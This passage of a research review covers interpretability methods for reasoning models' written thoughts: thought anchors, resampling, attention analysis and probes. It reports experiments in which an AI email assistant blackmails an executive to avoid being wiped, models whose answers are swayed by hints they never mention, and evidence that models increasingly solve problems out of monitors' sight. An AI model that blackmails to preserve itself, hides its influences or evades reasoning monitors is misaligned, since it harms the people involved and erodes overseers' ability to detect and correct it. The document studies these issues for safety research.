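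This fits the ICML claim that distillation installs new mechanisms, but the test is strict. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees or less, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss a feature that had rotated during training. The base-derived backtracking vector from the previous section would only just have passed, at 0.74, but it worked about as well as the distilled model's own vector. The method also failed to find at least 40% of the features in the model they came from. That miss rate is too low to explain why almost nothing appeared in the base model, so the directions probably did change, though this doesn't necessarily mean the model gained a new skill.

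Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, approached the question by limiting how much distillation could change. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces but left its original weights alone. To each weight matrix W they added the simplest possible correction:

W′x = Wx + b(a · x)

The product a · x is a number that measures how strongly the input points along a, and the correction adds the direction b multiplied by that number. So b resembles a category vector, and a resembles the classifier that determines when to use it, but the correction doesn't require running a second model.

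With 448 of these corrections, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 23.3% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on the same traces. Across three benchmarks, the corrections recovered 73% to 90% of the gain while training fewer than 0.03% as many parameters as the model has. This suggests that distillation can get most of its effect by redirecting what the starting model can already do. But 0.03% of 32 billion is still almost 10 million parameters, the starting model had already learned to follow instructions, and 1,000 traces is very few compared with the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used for distillation. The team also tried steering with the learned directions, with inconclusive results. The directions had no noticeable effect until they were scaled to more than 50 times their normal activation, and then the model mostly tended to backtrack.

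Another way around the problem of weak vectors is to skip them and let the reasoning model write a few tokens itself. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, had a tiny base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, write solutions while the much larger Qwen3-8B reasoning model calculated its own probabilities for each next token. They scored the disagreement as:

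s = −Σ p_base(y) log p_reasoning(y)

The score is high when tokens that are likely under the base model are unlikely under the reasoning model. Wherever the score spiked, the reasoning model generated one token, and then the base model resumed generating.

Most of the disagreement fell on about 8% of tokens, often early in the solution. Among the tokens the researchers could classify as planning or calculation, planning words such as "first", "but" and "wait" made up 33.3% of the replacements but only 1.9% of the base model's ordinary output. In one example about goals in a soccer match, the base model on its own kept repeating a wrong answer. It reached the right answer when the larger model supplied tokens such as "Hmm" and "Wait".

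Replacing about 4% of tokens raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 13.0% to 29.1%. Replacing 25% of tokens at random positions raised it only to 26.4%, so the choice of position matters a great deal. The paper's headline claim is a 91% recovery of the gap to the 0.6B reasoning model with 4% of tokens replaced, but this counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right. By ordinary accuracy, the recovery is 53%. The inserted tokens come from the 8B reasoning model, and measured against that model, the recovery in accuracy is about 25%.

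Shen and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B with its distilled version, one of the pairs in the October hybrid. Replacing about 12% of tokens recovered 61% of the accuracy gap on MATH500, while steering about 16% of tokens had recovered 3.5%. The base model can evidently write most of a good solution if it gets the right token at certain points, and the steering vectors failed to produce those tokens. A failed hybrid is therefore weak evidence that the base model lacks most of the skills involved. However, the inserted tokens themselves may carry the skill that distillation taught.

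Shen and colleagues also tried ignoring the disagreement and using the 8B model whenever the base model's uncertainty about its next token was high. This version replaced about 8% of tokens and reached 65.8% accuracy, higher than the original method reached while replacing 13%. The base model's uncertainty was enough to identify the points where it needed help, so at those points it lacked a good choice of what to write next.

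## Experiments that resample the written reasoning

Shen and colleagues could change a whole solution by replacing a few of its tokens, so some points in a solution seem to matter far more than others. Bogdan and colleagues looked for such points in traces that a reasoning model had written by itself. They measured how much the final answers changed when the model wrote something else in place of a given sentence. They call the most influential sentences thought anchors.

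To choose the ten problems behind their 20 traces, they ran the distilled Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 competition questions from the MATH dataset. They picked problems that the model got right 25% to 75% of the time, and kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. The method needs problems like these because no sentence can change the answer if the model always gives the same one.

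GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories adapted from the steering work's scheme. All the examples below except the last come from a trace about a number in base 16.

| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates the question | "I need to find out how many bits" |
| Plan generation | Decides what to do next | "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." |
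| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact or formula | "Each digit represents a power of 16." |
| Active computation | Calculates | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
| Uncertainty management | Voices doubt or backtracks | "Wait, is that always the case?" |
| Result consolidation | Sums up a result so far | "That's five digits in total." |
| Self checking | Verifies earlier steps | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
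| Final answer emission | States the answer | "Therefore, the answer is" |

Active computation made up 32.7% of the sentences, fact retrieval 20.1%, plan generation 15.5% and uncertainty management 14.0%.

### Forcing an answer or letting the model finish

Earlier studies often measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model. Bogdan and colleagues also did this, cutting the trace after each sentence, adding "Therefore, the final answer is", and recording 100 answers. They used the KL divergence to compare the answers from cutting just before a sentence with those from cutting just after it.

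Computation sentences caused the largest shifts, which makes sense because a calculation puts a number into the text that the model can give as its answer. But the calculation may have been inevitable once the model had chosen its plan. The measurement misses any influence the plan had, because the model still can't answer right after writing it.

Counterfactual importance avoids this by letting the model finish. The researchers generate 100 rollouts that keep sentence S, and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence there and carries on. The score is:

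importance(S) = D[p(answer | a sentence with a different meaning instead of S) ‖ p(answer | S)]

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gets the right one 40% of the time without the sentence and 80% with it. The score is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The score is never negative, so a sentence that makes the right answer less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely.

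The new sentence must differ in meaning from the original. The model often writes nearly the same thing again, and such rollouts are little evidence of whether the sentence mattered. The team therefore used a small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and kept only replacements whose cosine similarity with the original was below 0.8. This threshold was the median similarity, so the filter removes about half of all replacements. For some sentences fewer than ten rollouts may remain, which makes the score noisy. This affects computation sentences more than planning ones, since the model tends to redo the same calculation.

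Small samples tend to inflate estimates of KL divergence, so this noise should make computation look more important than it is. Even so, plan generation and uncertainty management consistently scored higher than computation and fact retrieval. The distilled Llama-8B showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

### How sentence 13 changed the answer

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would give 20 for five digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

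The model first falls into the trap, concluding by sentence 11 that the answer is 20. The share of rollouts that end correctly falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model suggests converting the number to decimal. It then calculates that the number is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and therefore has 19 binary digits. The model notes the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the arithmetic, and eventually suggests that leading zeros explain the difference.

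Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because 20 is still the only answer in the text. Sentence 12 raises the possibility that a leading zero affects the count, but accuracy didn't rise until a new plan appeared.

Bogdan and colleagues give five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. In two of them, the model also began to convert the number, and those rollouts ended in correct answers. The other three ended in wrong answers, although one started with the statement that 6 is 0110 in binary, which is almost the full explanation.

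The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. The researchers compare how often a later sentence, or a close paraphrase, appears when the earlier sentence is kept and when it is replaced with a different one. In one trace, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s there are in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It subtracted 98 from 187, its count of 4s, and wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence made each of five later sentences of doubt or checking 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. One of the five proposed rechecking the hundreds place, but the model had missed a 4 in the units place. There are 188 4s, and the model's final answer was still wrong.

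### Looking for the same sentences in the attention

Resampling uses only the model's text, so Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads to see whether the important sentences stand out internally. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads concentrate their attention on a few sentences. The researchers call these receiver heads and found them using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far from the rest.

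Receiver heads attended most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, and very little to computation. Attention weights don't show whether a head matters for the answer, so the team also removed heads and measured accuracy on 32 problems. The intact model scored 64.1%. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference. Removing 512 receiver heads, more than a quarter of the model's 1,920 heads, reduced accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 37.3% after removing the same number of other heads from the same layers (p = 0.02). Most of that drop isn't specific to receiver heads, since removing the other heads lowered accuracy by about 27 points and removing receiver heads instead lowered it by only about ten more.

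It is also unclear whether reasoning training produces this pattern. In the distilled Qwen-14B, the most attended sentences received about 1.8 times as much attention from these heads as in its base model, but the researchers found no such difference for Llama-8B. A sentence's position also affects its score. Later sentences compete with more earlier text for attention, which lowers their scores, but they are closer to the sentences that follow, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues found no evidence that these position effects invalidated their results, but they corrected for them only minimally.

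Another method, attention suppression, blocks all attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and measures how much the predictions for later tokens change. This targets the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. But the model never encountered blocked sentences in training, so its predictions may change just because the input is unfamiliar.

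Suppression and resampling had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Receiver-head scores had correlations of 0.22 with resampling and 0.19 with suppression. The correlation between suppression and resampling was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, but these relationships are weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ranks. Some of the mismatch must come from sampling noise, and some from the methods measuring different things. Self-checking sentences, for example, were among the most attended but had fairly low counterfactual importance. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a replication on court cases, also found little overlap between the measures, although it used different models for different techniques.

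The three methods therefore provide some evidence that planning and doubt have a special role, but they aren't interchangeable for identifying which particular sentence mattered.

### Ideas that come back

Counterfactual importance can also be misleadingly low for a sentence that expresses an essential idea. If the researchers remove the sentence, the model may express the same idea a few lines later and reach the same answer.

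*Thought Branches* deals with this by removing the idea repeatedly. After each resampling, the software looks for the closest match to the original sentence in the new text. If the match is similar enough, it resamples again from that point. The number of rounds that the idea survives is its resilience. A stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, then uses only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

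importance++(S) = D[p(answer | nothing like S from that point on) ‖ p(answer | S)]

Suppose again that the model is right 80% of the time with a plan and 40% without it, but that it returns to the plan in three quarters of the rollouts after the plan is removed. Overall accuracy after removal is then 70%, and the original score is only about 0.03. The stricter score is still 0.38.

The stricter score selects rollouts in which an idea never returns, and these may be unusual in other ways. For example, the model may have settled on a different answer early, making the idea irrelevant.

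### Does self-preservation drive blackmail?

The team applied the new measures to a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research. An AI email assistant called Alex learns that its company will wipe it in a few minutes, at 5 pm, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose him. For each of four openly available reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence.

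Self-preservation statements in the traces, such as "My primary goal is survival", had little measured effect on blackmail, though a reader could easily take them as the motive. All categories of sentence looked about equally important under the original score, but under the stricter one planning sentences stood out, and self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmailed half the time, a score of 0.003 would mean a change of about four percentage points. Self-preservation sentences were also the least resilient category in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds, and inserting extra ones had almost no effect.

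The researchers suggest that these sentences are mostly rationalizations. That seems right for the sentences, but the result is much weaker evidence about whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. Every rollout keeps the prompt, which describes the wipe and tells the model to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals. A planning sentence can also contain the motive, as in one of the paper's examples, which is to threaten exposure unless the executive cancels the wipe. And a model could represent a goal in its activations without writing it down. *Thought Branches* describes the result as a null finding, not definitive evidence.

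Testing for internal causes requires changing the activations. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju, 2026) did this for a simpler question. At each written step, the experiment swapped in activations from a run with a different fact, which should change the answer to a known value. The swap produced the expected answer for 76.9% of steps in Qwen3-4B, compared with 88.2% for the usual test of editing the text. Editing the text therefore overstated how much the written steps mattered here, and the two tests may also disagree in the blackmail scenario.

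### Why handwritten edits are a poor test

Many earlier experiments edited traces by inserting sentences the researchers had written. *Thought Branches* compared this with inserting the model's own sentences, in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The inserted sentences expressed thoughts such as doubt or an ethical concern. To get the model's own sentences, the team resampled at the chosen point and selected ones with the intended meaning.

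Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other models or from other traces by the same model, barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. A researcher who tried only handwritten sentences might wrongly conclude that the written reasoning did not influence the decision.

The immediate effects were more similar, and whether resampling worked better depended on the task. In the blackmail scenario, 67.4% of resampled insertions and 64.7% of handwritten ones changed the model's plan in the next few lines. On mathematics problems, 55.1% of resampled insertions and 64.7% of handwritten ones did so.

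The resampled sentences may also differ in content. In one example, the model has just written that the executive's lover might use his passcode to interfere with the wipe. The resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative," responds to this idea much more directly than a stock phrase like "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The conference slides for *Thought Branches* suggest that models may disregard a sentence from another source either as something they wouldn't have written or as irrelevant, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

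### Hints that the model never mentions

A trace can also leave out something that influenced the answer. *Thought Branches* gave the distilled Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." It found 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each, it selected a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

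They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the trace, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more of the trace, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had influenced the written reasoning, which then influenced the model's answers even when the prompt no longer contained the hint.

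*Thought Branches* uses the term "nudged reasoning" for cases where an unmentioned hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. If unmentioned influences usually work this way, someone checking a trace for a single lie may not find one.

Part of the gradual rise would probably happen without any hint, because the further a trace has gone, the more likely a continuation is to reach the trace's original answer. Comparing these traces with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answer would help isolate the hint's effect. The drop in "Wait" doesn't have this problem, since the researchers measured it across all their traces.

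### Reducing the cost

*Thought Anchors* used roughly 288,000 rollouts to study 20 traces, with 100 rollouts for each of about 2,900 sentences. For a hiring experiment, *Thought Branches* used a design that takes less compute. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants for an IT job, and the same résumés appeared under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. The team generated 500 traces for each version, resampled once from each sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences.

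Writing a sentence such as "But the question is whether to interview" raised the chance of an interview by up to 7.5 percentage points. "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the outcome. Sentences that favoured an interview were slightly more common for names suggesting a Black woman than for those suggesting a white man (a correlation of 0.25). This design can identify biases across many traces, but it can't show precisely the effect of a sentence in a single trace.

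Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, take much less compute than resampling once the training labels exist. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* found that probes could predict which sentences would score as important under resampling. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a step was removable, and they reached at least 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes used only activations from that step, which can't depend on what the model writes later.

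A probe might partly succeed at predicting which steps matter by recognising plans, since Bogdan and colleagues could also identify the eight sentence categories fairly well from activations. Its success therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model represents importance itself. In the second study, probes on activations did better than methods based on the text alone, which suggests that they detect more than the type of sentence. However, that study's labels for removable steps also came from an activation-based method, which may have given the probes an advantage.

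Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used probes to find the point where a model settles on its answer. The model often settles in a single step, and the text after that step does not change the answer's probability. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with a negligible loss of performance.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid both training and resampling. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence at a time and measures how probable the rest of the existing trace becomes. It then fits a linear model:

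log P(sentence t) ≈ c + Σ βₛ · (1 if sentence s is present, 0 if not)

Here s runs over the sentences of the question and the sentences before t, and βₛ estimates how much sentence s contributes to sentence t. Because the text already exists, a single forward pass gives the probability of every token in it. A 144-sentence trace needs about 144 passes, plus one for each sentence of the question, while resampling needs 14,400 rollouts, each of which takes a pass for every new token. On grade-school word problems, the scores matched the models' behaviour up to 15% to 30% better than the attention suppression method from *Thought Anchors*.

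AttriCoT can show that the decimal conversion in the base-16 problem made the later arithmetic more probable. But because it never has the model generate a different continuation, it can't show that the model would often have answered 20 without the conversion.

### When models need less written reasoning

No text-based method can find a step that the model doesn't write down. This also matters for safety, because developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

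One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, that base models that predict text better also reason better without written steps. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

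If a model solves a problem internally and writes out a solution anyway, replacing any one sentence will rarely change the answer, so every sentence will have an importance near zero. These scores would correctly show that the text had little influence, but they wouldn't show what produced the answer. Thought anchors were discovered in distilled 8B and 14B models from early 2025, which wrote thousands of tokens on problems they often got wrong. A model like GPT-6 Astra might solve the same problems without writing out any reasoning.

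Resampling should remain useful for tasks too long or difficult for a model to complete internally, because the model has to write down some intermediate results and use them later. But the range of such tasks is shrinking. The probes that need less compute have the same limitation, because they are trained on labels that describe written steps.
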